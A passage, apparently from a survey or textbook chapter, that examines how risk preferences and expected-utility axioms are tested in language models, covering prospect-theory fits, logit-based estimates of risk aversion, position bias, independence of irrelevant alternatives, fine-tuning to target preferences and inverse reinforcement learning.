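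The strong test can still mislead when the answers come from different people. Suppose 70 people out of 100 choose the sure 3,000 in 88% of trials, and therefore the 25% chance in 62%, while the other 30 strongly prefer the 4,000 gamble in both pairs. Overall, the safer option gets about 62% of the choices in the first pair and 44% in the second. The majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one, although all 100 people maximise expected utility with Fechner noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that mixtures can produce such patterns, but object that a test which allows for every possible mixture hardly ever rejects anything. When they simulated choosers who clearly violated expected utility, this permissive test rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and the strong test rejected it in 9,727. Repeated answers from one language model to one fixed prompt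 do not mix people in this way, although pooling answers to different wordings could create a similar mixture.

A test may also miss the common ratio effect because of the lotteries it uses. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested a simulated chooser with the Allais pattern built in on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 combinations produced a reversal, and in all of them the sure prize was between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected value. A language model may therefore pass a common ratio test with arbitrary numbers because most such numbers don't produce a reversal, even in a chooser with the Allais pattern.

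### Prospect theory and its fits to language models

The simulated chooser follows prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in the same 1979 paper. It replaces expected utility with three assumptions. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo. Losses count more than equal gains, by a factor λ (a different λ from the scale parameter of the Fechner model). And people replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p), often given by

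w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

When γ is below 1, the chooser gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With γ = 0.7, an 80% chance has a weight of 0.68, a 25% chance 0.29 and a 20% chance 0.26. If the value of a gain x is x^0.8, 4,000 is worth 1.26 times as much as 3,000. The 80% gamble is then worth 0.85 times as much as the sure 3,000, but the 20% gamble is worth 1.10 times as much as the 25% one, so the chooser switches from the smaller prize to the larger one even without noise. The violation of independence need not be large. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that shifting the mixing probabilities by 0.02 can reconcile a prospect-theory account of these choices with an approximate version of independence.

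Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, fitted a version of this theory to the choices of 20 language models and of 360 people in the United States. They used three basic pairs of lotteries:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for sure
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

Each pair of lotteries appeared once with gains and once with losses. The prompt either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from each lottery. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and asked for the answer alone, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical explanation. This gave 324 questions, which each model answered ten times at a temperature of 1.

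The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Among the leading commercial systems in the study, the correlation between a reasoning model's choices and a perfect expected-payoff maximiser's was between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and only 0.14 for people. Neither group closely resembled people, and the highest correlation between one of these commercial systems and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

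Ge and colleagues described the choices in more detail by fitting four parameters. These were the exponent σ in the value function x^σ, a parameter γ that controls the probability weights, and two values of a decisiveness parameter β, one for gains and one for losses. The β values serve as the scale parameters of a Fechner model that uses prospect-theory values in place of expected utilities. They limited β to between 0.01, where choices are close to coin flips, and 1,000, where choices are almost deterministic.

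| Chooser | β for gains, stated probabilities | β for losses, stated probabilities | β for gains, past payoffs | β for losses, past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 221 | 244 | 4.81 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (conversational) | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
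| Gemini 2.5 Flash (conversational) | 27 | 42 | 2.61 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

With stated probabilities, σ and γ were between about 0.8 and 0.9 for nearly all of these choosers, including the people, so in the fit the groups differ almost entirely in β. But a low β doesn't have to mean random answers. All the models gave fairly one-sided answers to any given question. The conversational models' answers changed with the order of the options, the gain or loss framing and the requested explanation. Prospect theory has no term for order or explanation, so the fit treats their effects as noise. A model that always took the first option would get the lowest possible β, although its behaviour would be perfectly predictable. The human values of β have a similar problem, because they combine each person's inconsistency with disagreements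 among 360 people.

The other two parameters are also hard to interpret. Because order and explanation have no effect in the theory, its four parameters are fitted to only six distinct choice probabilities when probabilities are stated. Two of the open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-32B-Think, made almost identical choices on these questions, with a correlation of at least 0.98. Yet the fitted σ and γ are 0.85 and 0.82 for the Qwen model, and 1.33 and 1.16 for the Olmo model. Both sets of values imply a preference for the option with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs, so the data cannot distinguish them. Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

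Loss aversion, λ, also can't be separated from β in choices where both options contain only losses, because λ multiplies both values and the choice depends only on the product of λ and β. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) makes the same point and measures loss aversion only in gambles that set a possible gain against a possible loss. Ge and colleagues had no such gambles, so they preferred separate βs for gains and losses. When they instead fitted the standard version, with λ and a single β, the human σ fell from 0.87 to 0.04 and γ from 0.79 to 0.13. The two versions fit the same data about equally well, but people looked much like the models under the first and extremely risk-averse under the second.

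Other studies find that prospect theory fits language models unevenly. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that the theory described larger models better than smaller ones, but the estimates of λ were unstable, with some models more sensitive to losses and others to gains. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) got the best fit by adding a tendency to accept or avoid gambles regardless of their value, and even then the average R² was 0.51.

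The estimates can also depend on what a model has just read. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstracts of three reviews of human loss aversion, whose estimates of λ ranged from 1.07 to 1.96. The models showed more loss aversion after abstracts that reported more of it. The prompt told them to use only the information provided, so the result may partly reflect instruction-following, but a λ measured under such conditions is still not a fixed trait of the model.

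### Independence tests on language models

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, without first assuming a utility function. The gambles all had the same three prizes, $0, $50 and $100, but different probabilities. The model chose between two gambles at a time. The gamble it chose stayed for the next round, and a new one, drawn at random from all possible combinations of probabilities, replaced the other. The model made 3,000 choices this way at a temperature of 1. Each prompt contained only the current pair, in random order.

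Gambles that the model likes survive longer in this procedure, so the record of winners is densest where its preferences are strongest. The method assumes that a new gamble z′ beats the current gamble z with probability

π(z′) / [π(z) + π(z′)],

where π(z) measures how attractive gamble z is. This is a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of a choice equal the difference between two scores, here the logarithms of π. Under that assumption the winners form a sample from a distribution proportional to π. The method thus relies on noise, since a model that never chose the less attractive gamble would not satisfy the formula.

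All the gambles fit in a triangle, with the three certain prizes at its corners. Expected utility implies that lines joining equally good gambles are straight and parallel, because independence makes the trade-off between probabilities the same everywhere. Cumulative prospect theory, a 1992 revision in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes, gives curves that fan out. Zhu and colleagues compared Gemma's map with a picture of each theory and concluded that neither theory qualitatively captured Gemma's preferences.

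They reached this conclusion by inspecting smoothed density plots, without fitting either theory or calculating how much sampling error could distort the map. They also used only one set of parameters for cumulative prospect theory. Fechner noise and trembles would leave the lines straight and parallel, because in both models the choice depends only on the two expected utilities. Random preference could bend the lines, because the map would average over many utility functions, each with its own set of lines. So even an accurate map with curved lines would not rule out random expected utility.

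Zhu and colleagues also asked the model for the most it would pay to play each gamble if it started with $100. These answers gave a much coarser map than the choices did, although the gambles were the same. As with people, a model's valuations and choices may reveal different preferences.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence directly on several families of models. The models answered "A", "B" or "Indifferent" to questions about money and morals, and their score for each condition was the share of items on which their answers satisfied it. Models that generated reasoning before answering scored higher. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarises the result by saying that violations are widespread but extra reasoning substantially reduces them. It also notes that continuity has no implications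 for a finite set of options, so a finite questionnaire can only test a stricter substitute.

A compliance score counts every departure from expected utility as a violation, whatever its cause. On the common ratio questions, the noisy chooser from the start of this section would comply in 55% of cases. If she became four times as decisive with the same utility function, she would choose the safer option 99.6% of the time on the first question and 80% on the second, and comply in 80% of cases. Reasoning could also raise a model's score by making its answers less noisy, without making its preferences more consistent with independence.

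In separate gambling tasks, Tak and colleagues did model noise, using a logistic choice rule. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble when the gamble's expected payoff became higher. A model that calculates expected payoffs and picks the larger one automatically satisfies independence, because it treats money itself as utility. Good performance on money lotteries may therefore reflect arithmetic skill and be a poor guide to how a model handles outcomes without a price. Mazeika and colleagues' test, which also models noise, includes such outcomes and compares a lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility.

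Allowing models to answer "Indifferent" creates another difficulty, because a model that always gave this answer would satisfy independence and transitivity perfectly. In one reasoning trace that Tak and colleagues print, Qwen3 considers answering "Indifferent" to a choice between $20 and $30, on the grounds that an AI cannot receive money, but then chooses the $30.

Buchanan and Foster test "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a third becomes available. A model can satisfy this condition while violating the separate condition of independence for lotteries.

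When a model's answer probabilities are readable, the common ratio test can help distinguish theories of error as well as count violations. Suppose the log odds of the safer option are 1.386 in the first pair, averaged over both option orders to cancel a constant position bias. Expected utility with Fechner noise predicts 0.347 in the scaled-down pair, provided the scale parameter is the same in both. Expected utility with trembles or random preference predicts 1.386 again. A negative value there would mean the model's preference had reversed, which is the violation the strong test looks for. Changing the temperature multiplies both log odds by the same number, so it changes neither their ratio nor their signs.

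## Risk aversion estimated from a language model's logits

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios. In their sample prompt, option A offers an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B offers 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. (The standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average.) The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token is the model's choice. Seven models have public weights, so the researchers could read the logits of "A" and "B". For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimated preferences from repeated answers.

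The logits contain more information than the answers. If A's logit exceeds B's by 8, the model replies "A" 99.97% of the time, and if the gap is 5, it does so 99.3% of the time. In both cases, twenty replies would most likely all be "A". Buchanan and Foster interpret the logits as utilities on the basis of a theorem about random choice.

### Sampling a token as a random utility model

Suppose a chooser adds random noise to the logit of each option and picks the highest total. The total for option i is uᵢ + τεᵢ, where τ is the temperature and the noise terms ε are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Option i wins if, for every other option j,

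εⱼ < εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ.

For a given value of εᵢ, the probability that a particular j loses is exp(−t·exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)), where t stands for exp(−εᵢ). Because the draws are independent, the probability that all the others lose is the product of these terms. If εᵢ has a Gumbel distribution, t has the density exp(−t) over the positive numbers. Averaging over t therefore gives

P(i) = ∫ exp(−t) · Πⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−t·exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)) dt = ∫ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K,

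with both integrals running from zero to infinity and K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ). The sum includes i itself, which contributes 1. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

Language models sample tokens using the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit model. With two options, it becomes the Fechner model with a logistic function, and at a temperature of 1 the difference between the two logits equals the log odds of the choice.

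*Logit* (Train, 2009) recounts the history of the logit formula. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an assumption about choice probabilities, and a year later Jacob Marschak showed that Luce's assumptions are consistent with utility maximisation. A. A. J. Marley found that Gumbel noise leads to the formula, and in 1974 Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that the formula implies Gumbel noise.

### What the theorem leaves open

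The theorem applies to any text. A model that completes "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" the highest logit, so the same derivation gives "Paris" the highest utility. Any set of positive probabilities fits the formula if we set uᵢ = τ ln P(i), so no pattern of answers to a single menu can contradict the formula. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarked that researchers can use, or misuse, the logit model without any theory of choice.

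The claim that a model has preferences becomes testable only when we compare prompts. Buchanan and Foster assume that the logit of an option in prompt x is

uᵢ(x) = κVᵢ + ζ(x).

Here Vᵢ is the utility of portfolio i, κ is the scale parameter, and ζ(x) is a constant added to every logit in a prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice. For V to represent a stable preference, it must depend only on the portfolio, not on the portfolio's letter, its place in the list, the other options or the wording. κ must also be the same in every prompt. A language model's architecture doesn't guarantee either condition.

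The theorem determines the theory of error only for repeated answers to the same prompt, where the distribution of the sampling noise is known exactly. The logits do not vary when the prompt is the same, so sampling noise cannot explain any departure from the formula. Such a departure might come from a position bias, an effect of the wording or the wrong utility function. Buchanan and Foster treat whatever remains after correcting for position as specification error.

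### Return, risk and the switching point

To turn logits into a risk attitude, Buchanan and Foster give the model a quadratic utility function, x − βx², for a return of x percent. Its average over all possible returns is μ − βE[x²], where μ is the expected return. Since the average square of a return equals σ² + μ², with σ the standard deviation, the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

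A positive β means risk aversion, and a β of zero means only the expected return counts. The formula can be calculated from a prompt that states only the mean and standard deviation, whereas the expected value of most other utility functions can't. It is also linear in β, so with the scale held fixed it avoids the problem that Apesteguia and Ballester identified, in which the predicted probability of gambling can rise with risk aversion.

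In the sample menu, σ² + μ² is 100 + 25 = 125 for option A and 400 + 144 = 544 for option B. Option B adds 7 points of expected return and increases σ² + μ² by 419, so it has the higher utility if β is below 7/419, or 0.0167. For Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Buchanan and Foster estimate a β of 0.005 and a scale of 0.284. The utilities are then 4.375 for A and 9.28 for B. Multiplying the difference of 4.905 by 0.284 gives log odds of 1.39, so the model chooses B, the riskier portfolio, about 80% of the time. With the same scale and no risk aversion, it would choose B 88% of the time.

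For the open models, estimating β takes an ordinary linear regression. The gap between the two logits should equal

Δu = α + κΔμ − κβΔR,

where Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ², and α is any advantage that the first option gets from its position. The slope on Δμ estimates κ. Dividing the slope on ΔR by the slope on Δμ and reversing the sign gives β. Buchanan and Foster used 680 menus, which an algorithm picked to make the two slopes as precise as possible, and left out pairs in which one portfolio was better on both counts.

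Buchanan and Foster could not see the closed models' logits, so they chose the values of α, κ and β that maximise the likelihood of the sampled answers. For this part of the study, they used 400 menus and sampled 20 answers per menu. The predicted probability of "A" is the logistic function of (α + κΔμ − κβΔR)/τ, where τ is the temperature. Only the ratio κ/τ can be estimated from the answers alone, so κ is measurable only because τ is known to be 1. McFadden describes an older alternative for repeated choices, introduced by Joseph Berkson in 1944, which converts the observed frequencies into log odds and fits a regression to them. Reading the logits amounts to using Berkson's method with unlimited repetitions.

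### Correcting for position

Buchanan and Foster presented every menu a second time with the two portfolios swapped. If a model adds a fixed bonus to the first option, the bonus has the same sign in both versions, while the difference in utility changes sign. Half the difference between the two logit gaps therefore removes the bonus:

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu_mirror).

Suppose the first option's logit gets a bonus of 1.4, and portfolio A's logit would otherwise be 0.5 below B's. The first option then leads by 0.9 when A comes first and by 1.9 when B does, so the model usually picks the first option in both orders. Half of 0.9 minus 1.9 is −0.5, the gap between A and B without the bonus, and half of their sum is 1.4, the bonus itself. Averaging the choice shares instead would understate the preference for B. A gets 71% of the choices when it comes first and 13% when it comes second, an average of 42%,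 but a logit gap of −0.5 corresponds to 38%.

The bonus can differ between pairs of portfolios, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. This matters because the bonus varies a great deal. For Qwen 3 14B, a model from Alibaba, the first option's bonus averaged 1.38 on the menus used for estimation, but when both options were the same portfolio, the logits of "A" and "B" differed by more than 7 on average. For the 8B version, the bonus averaged +0.30 on the estimation menus and about −1 on randomly drawn ones, so even its sign depended on the menus. This variation is a bigger problem for the fit to the closed models, which allows only one constant, α, for all the menus.

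Position also affects choices between different portfolios, contrary to Buchanan and Foster's argument that the bias has no economic consequence because it operates only between identical ones. In their appendix, they report how often an open model picked the same position in both orders, which means that the order decided the outcome. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of those designed to be close to indifference.

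### Twelve risk attitudes

The last column of this table applies each model's estimates to the sample menu.

| Model | β | Scale κ | Predicted share choosing the riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 86% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | over 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.162 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 72% |
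| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 53% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 93% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 82% |

Every estimate of β is positive, so all twelve models are risk-averse in the fit. The estimates are also well below the switching point of 0.0167, so all twelve models rank the riskier portfolio higher in this menu. How often they choose it depends mostly on the scale. Ministral has the highest β, but Llama 3.1 8B chooses the riskier portfolio slightly less often because its answers are closer to 50/50. A user who saw only the answers could easily mistake this randomness for risk aversion.

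For the open models, the formula explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps. These figures overstate the fit, because the algorithm that picked the menus favours large differences in return and risk. On randomly drawn menus, the formula explained only 48% to 71%. For the closed models, the fit is reported as a pseudo-R², which measures how much the fitted model improves on the likelihood of a simpler one. It ranges from 0.43 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These values are on a different scale from the open models' figures. For example, if a language model's true choice probabilities were 80% to 20% on every menu, predicting them perfectly would score only 0.28 against a coin flip.

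The quadratic form is an assumption, and it implies that utility peaks at a return of 1/(2β) percent, after which more money makes the chooser worse off. The peak is at 100% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet but at 44% for Ministral, which is below the 55% standard deviation of the riskiest portfolios in the study. A positive β also doesn't show that a model maximises expected utility, because a model that ranked portfolios, for instance, by the ratio of return to standard deviation would also demand more return for more risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits many forms of utility function to a model's choices, including power utility and prospect theory, but it still assumes logistic noise.

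### Six checks on the utility interpretation

Buchanan and Foster tested six conditions, each with an index from 0 to 1. Completeness is the probability that the answer is one of the permitted letters. Reflexivity requires equal probabilities for two identical portfolios. Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Transitivity measures how often the model ranks a above c when it ranks a above b and b above c. Continuity requires the preference to cross indifference somewhere on the way from a worse portfolio to a better one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third becomes available.

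All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other results varied.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
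| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The perfect continuity scores mean little. The test starts from a worse and a better portfolio, as the model ranks them, and checks only that the log odds are negative at some point between them and positive at another. A sudden jump from strong dislike to strong preference would pass. The monotonicity result is more informative, but it shows only that the model usually picks an option that is better on both counts, which requires no trade-off.

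Transitivity is a harder test, since a model that answered the third comparison at random would score 0.5. But a third of the comparisons in the chains had an option that was better on both counts, and every open model picked it every time. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest score, though some of its apparent cycles may be sampling error, because Buchanan and Foster ranked each pair by the majority of 25 answers. That majority can easily favor the wrong option when the true probability of choosing each one is close to 50%.

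### When a third option changes the odds

Luce derived the logit formula from the assumption of IIA. Gerard Debreu raised a famous objection to it, which is usually told with buses. A commuter takes her car half the time and a red bus half the time. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, IIA requires the odds between car and red bus to stay even. If the odds between the two buses are also even, the share of car trips must fall to a third. But if she doesn't care about colour, she will presumably go on driving half the time. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) notes that a dominated decoy, an option that is worse than another in every respect, can also change people's choices.

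A chooser who violates IIA may therefore still have a ranking. The commuter's preferences are sensible, and only the theory of independent errors fails. Buchanan and Foster, however, added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others, which makes a violation harder to reconcile with sensible preferences. With independent Gumbel noise, the new option takes some of the choices but leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. In a random preference model with β always positive, nobody chooses the new option, so the odds also stay the same. A tremble can make the odds more one-sided, because the random picks are now spread over three options, but only by a factor of at most 1.5.

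Gemma 4's index of 0.122 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 15. None of these theories of error can produce such a change if the model's preferences are the same in both menus. For Llama 3.1 8B, with an index of 0.920, the factor is only about 1.2. But Gemma 4's scale is nearly forty times as large, so the same change in utility moves its log odds much further. Dividing each model's shift by its scale converts it into points of expected return, roughly 2 for Gemma 4 and 4 for Llama, so Llama's shift is larger by this measure. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned versions of one model to have different scales, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.50 as the scale rose from 1 to 4. Ranking models by this index therefore partly ranks them by decisiveness. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the index comes from repeated answers, and any chance difference between the two menus counts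 as a shift, so sampling error also lowers the index.

Across the twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's table, the correlation between reflexivity and IIA scores is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a reflexivity of zero and one of the highest IIA scores, while Gemma 2 has high reflexivity and a low IIA score. The table therefore gives little support to their suggestion that sensitivity to position also causes the IIA failures, which they base on the claim that the two indices "covary strongly".

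The failure also occurs on questions that have correct answers. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes a test of an online service that reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Over 299,463 calls, every added option changed the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival, and the shift grew with the logarithm of the number of options. Since the correct answers don't depend on preference, the cause may be how such systems process lists, which may also affect a language model's IIA score.

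### Other wordings and longer answers

Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open models with two other prompts. One presented the options in a compact layout, and the other replaced words such as "choose" with neutral synonyms. The portfolios did not change, but some of the estimated risk attitudes did.

| Model | β, original prompt | β, compact prompt | β, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
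| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B kept much the same risk attitude under all three prompts. Ministral was the most risk-averse model under the original prompt but in the middle of the group under the other two. Llama 3.1 8B was the second most risk-averse under the original prompt, nearly risk-neutral under the compact one and the most risk-averse under the neutral one. The standard errors for β are at most 0.0004, but they describe the uncertainty for a given wording. Anyone estimating a model's general risk attitude would also have to count the variation between wordings as error, and for some of these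 models that variation is by far the larger part of the error.

Reasoning before the answer also changes the estimates. All twelve models answered with a single token, without reasoning, but in a separate test four of the open models had to explain their reasoning first. The scale rose for all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, so its predicted share of riskier choices in the sample menu rises from 53% to 71%. Ministral also became less risk-averse, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B became more risk-averse. Reasoning did not remove the position bias, and for Llama the first option's bonus grew from the equivalent of about 4 points of expected return to 14.

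These were small models following an instruction to explain themselves. Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options had almost no effect on models trained to reason, and their comparisons of open models suggest that this is due to training in mathematical reasoning. Such models might therefore do much better on reflexivity. They also mostly pick the higher expected payoff, so their β might be near zero. Buchanan and Foster say that their estimates describe the preference a model has before it reasons, and that this preference may not carry over to decisions outside portfolio choice. People's attitudes to risk also differ between domains.

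### Stable order, unstable intensity

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of the portfolios is relatively stable, but the intensity of its preferences is not. The evidence that intensity varies is strong. The odds change when a third option appears, and the estimated scale was 7% to 47% higher on randomly drawn menus than on the original ones for all seven open models. The random menus have smaller differences in return and risk, so the logit gap seems to grow less than proportionally with the difference in utility, whereas the formula assumes a constant scale.

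In the same comparison, β changed by no more than about 12%. This supports the claim that the ordering is stable, because β fixes which portfolios are equally good and so determines the ordering completely, while κ affects only the intensity. The high transitivity scores also support the claim. But both results come from one wording, and the analysis had already removed the effect of position.

A change in a prompt's wording can reverse which of two portfolios a model is more likely to choose. Suppose one has an 8% return and a 15% standard deviation, and the other has a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation. The riskier portfolio has the higher utility if β is below 0.0053. Ministral's estimated β is above this value under the original prompt and below it under the compact one, so the predicted share of riskier choices rises from 39% to 52%. Neither preference is strong, so a user might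 not notice the change in a handful of answers.

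## Agents whose preferences are known in advance

An estimate of a model's risk attitude is hard to check when nobody knows the true value. Buchanan and Foster therefore fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the trained model's weights to target a chosen β, and then applied their portfolio estimator to each. The targets were β = 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and β = 0.0045, both below their estimate of 0.0091 for the original model.

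The target utility function implies a logit gap of κ(Δμ − βΔR) on every training menu. Training penalised the model for any difference between its actual gap and this value. In the sample menu, the riskier portfolio adds 7 points of expected return and 419 to σ² + μ², so its utility should be higher by 6.96 at the lower target β and by 5.11 at the higher one. Further penalties discouraged the model from favouring a letter when both portfolios were the same, from changing its odds when a dominated third option was added, and from choosing in cycles.

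| | Original model | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Estimated scale κ | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| Variation explained | 89% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| IIA | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |
| Predicted share choosing the riskier sample portfolio | 53% | 99.9% | 97% |

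Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by the reported standard errors, 0.000003 and 0.000017, although Buchanan and Foster state that they lie inside. The misses are tiny in practice, since neither changes the utility difference in the sample menu by more than 0.03 points of return. The estimator also recovered the scale, returning 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991 for three near-risk-neutral versions trained with κ set to 1, 2 and 4.

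These results show that the estimator works when its assumptions are true. The training target had exactly the form that the estimator fits, a quadratic utility function with a constant scale, so the results can't show that the preferences of a model without this training have that form. A harder test would be to train a model to have a different form of utility function, or a preference that changes from prompt to prompt, and check whether the estimator's output reveals that its assumptions are false.

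A correct β also doesn't guarantee the other properties of a stable preference. An earlier training objective that concentrated on the utility target produced models with the right β and an even better fit at both targets. Their IIA scores were only 0.587 and 0.355, equivalent to shifts of roughly 1.3 and 2 points of return when a dominated option appeared. With the added penalties, the shifts fell to about 0.6 and 0.1 points.

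It remains unclear whether the installed preference holds in unfamiliar situations. The test menus were new to the models, but their expected returns (2% to 18%) and standard deviations (10% to 55%) fell within the training ranges (2% to 26% and 10% to 80%), and the prompt was the same. Buchanan and Foster did not test the fine-tuned models with other wordings, with reasoning, or outside portfolio choice. Wording matters because the compact prompt alone had changed the original model's β by more than fine-tuning to the higher target did.

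### From single choices to sequences of actions

Reinforcement learning is another way to produce agents with a known objective. The experimenter writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The resulting policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to revealed preference in economics.

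Actions have delayed consequences, so the immediate reward is not enough to explain a choice. The usual measure of an action's worth is Q*(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Later rewards count for less, by a discount rate γ per step. The usual theory of error, called Boltzmann rationality, is

P(a | s) = exp(κQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(κQ*(s, b)).

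With two actions, a and b, this becomes

P(a | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)])),

which is the Fechner model with a logistic function and with Q* in place of expected utility. The machine-learning literature often calls κ a temperature, although a higher value makes the choices less random.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now, which ends the task, or walk to a room and open one of ten doors, each with a reward of 5 behind it. With a discount rate of 0.9, walking is worth 4.5. At κ = 1, the log odds of walking are −0.5, so the agent walks 38% of the time. Oddly, when a task involves a sequence of choices, Q* is calculated as if the agent will make no mistakes later, even though the same formula predicts that it will.

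### Separating a preference from the way it is pursued

Boltzmann rationality makes a strong assumption about how an agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They model an agent as a reward function and a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner accounts for all the agent's mistakes and biases.

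For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy, such as one that produces that policy whatever the reward is. Observed behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. More observations would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Reading a language model's logits doesn't avoid the problem, because logits also reveal the policy, one prompt at a time.

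A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces the behaviour we see.
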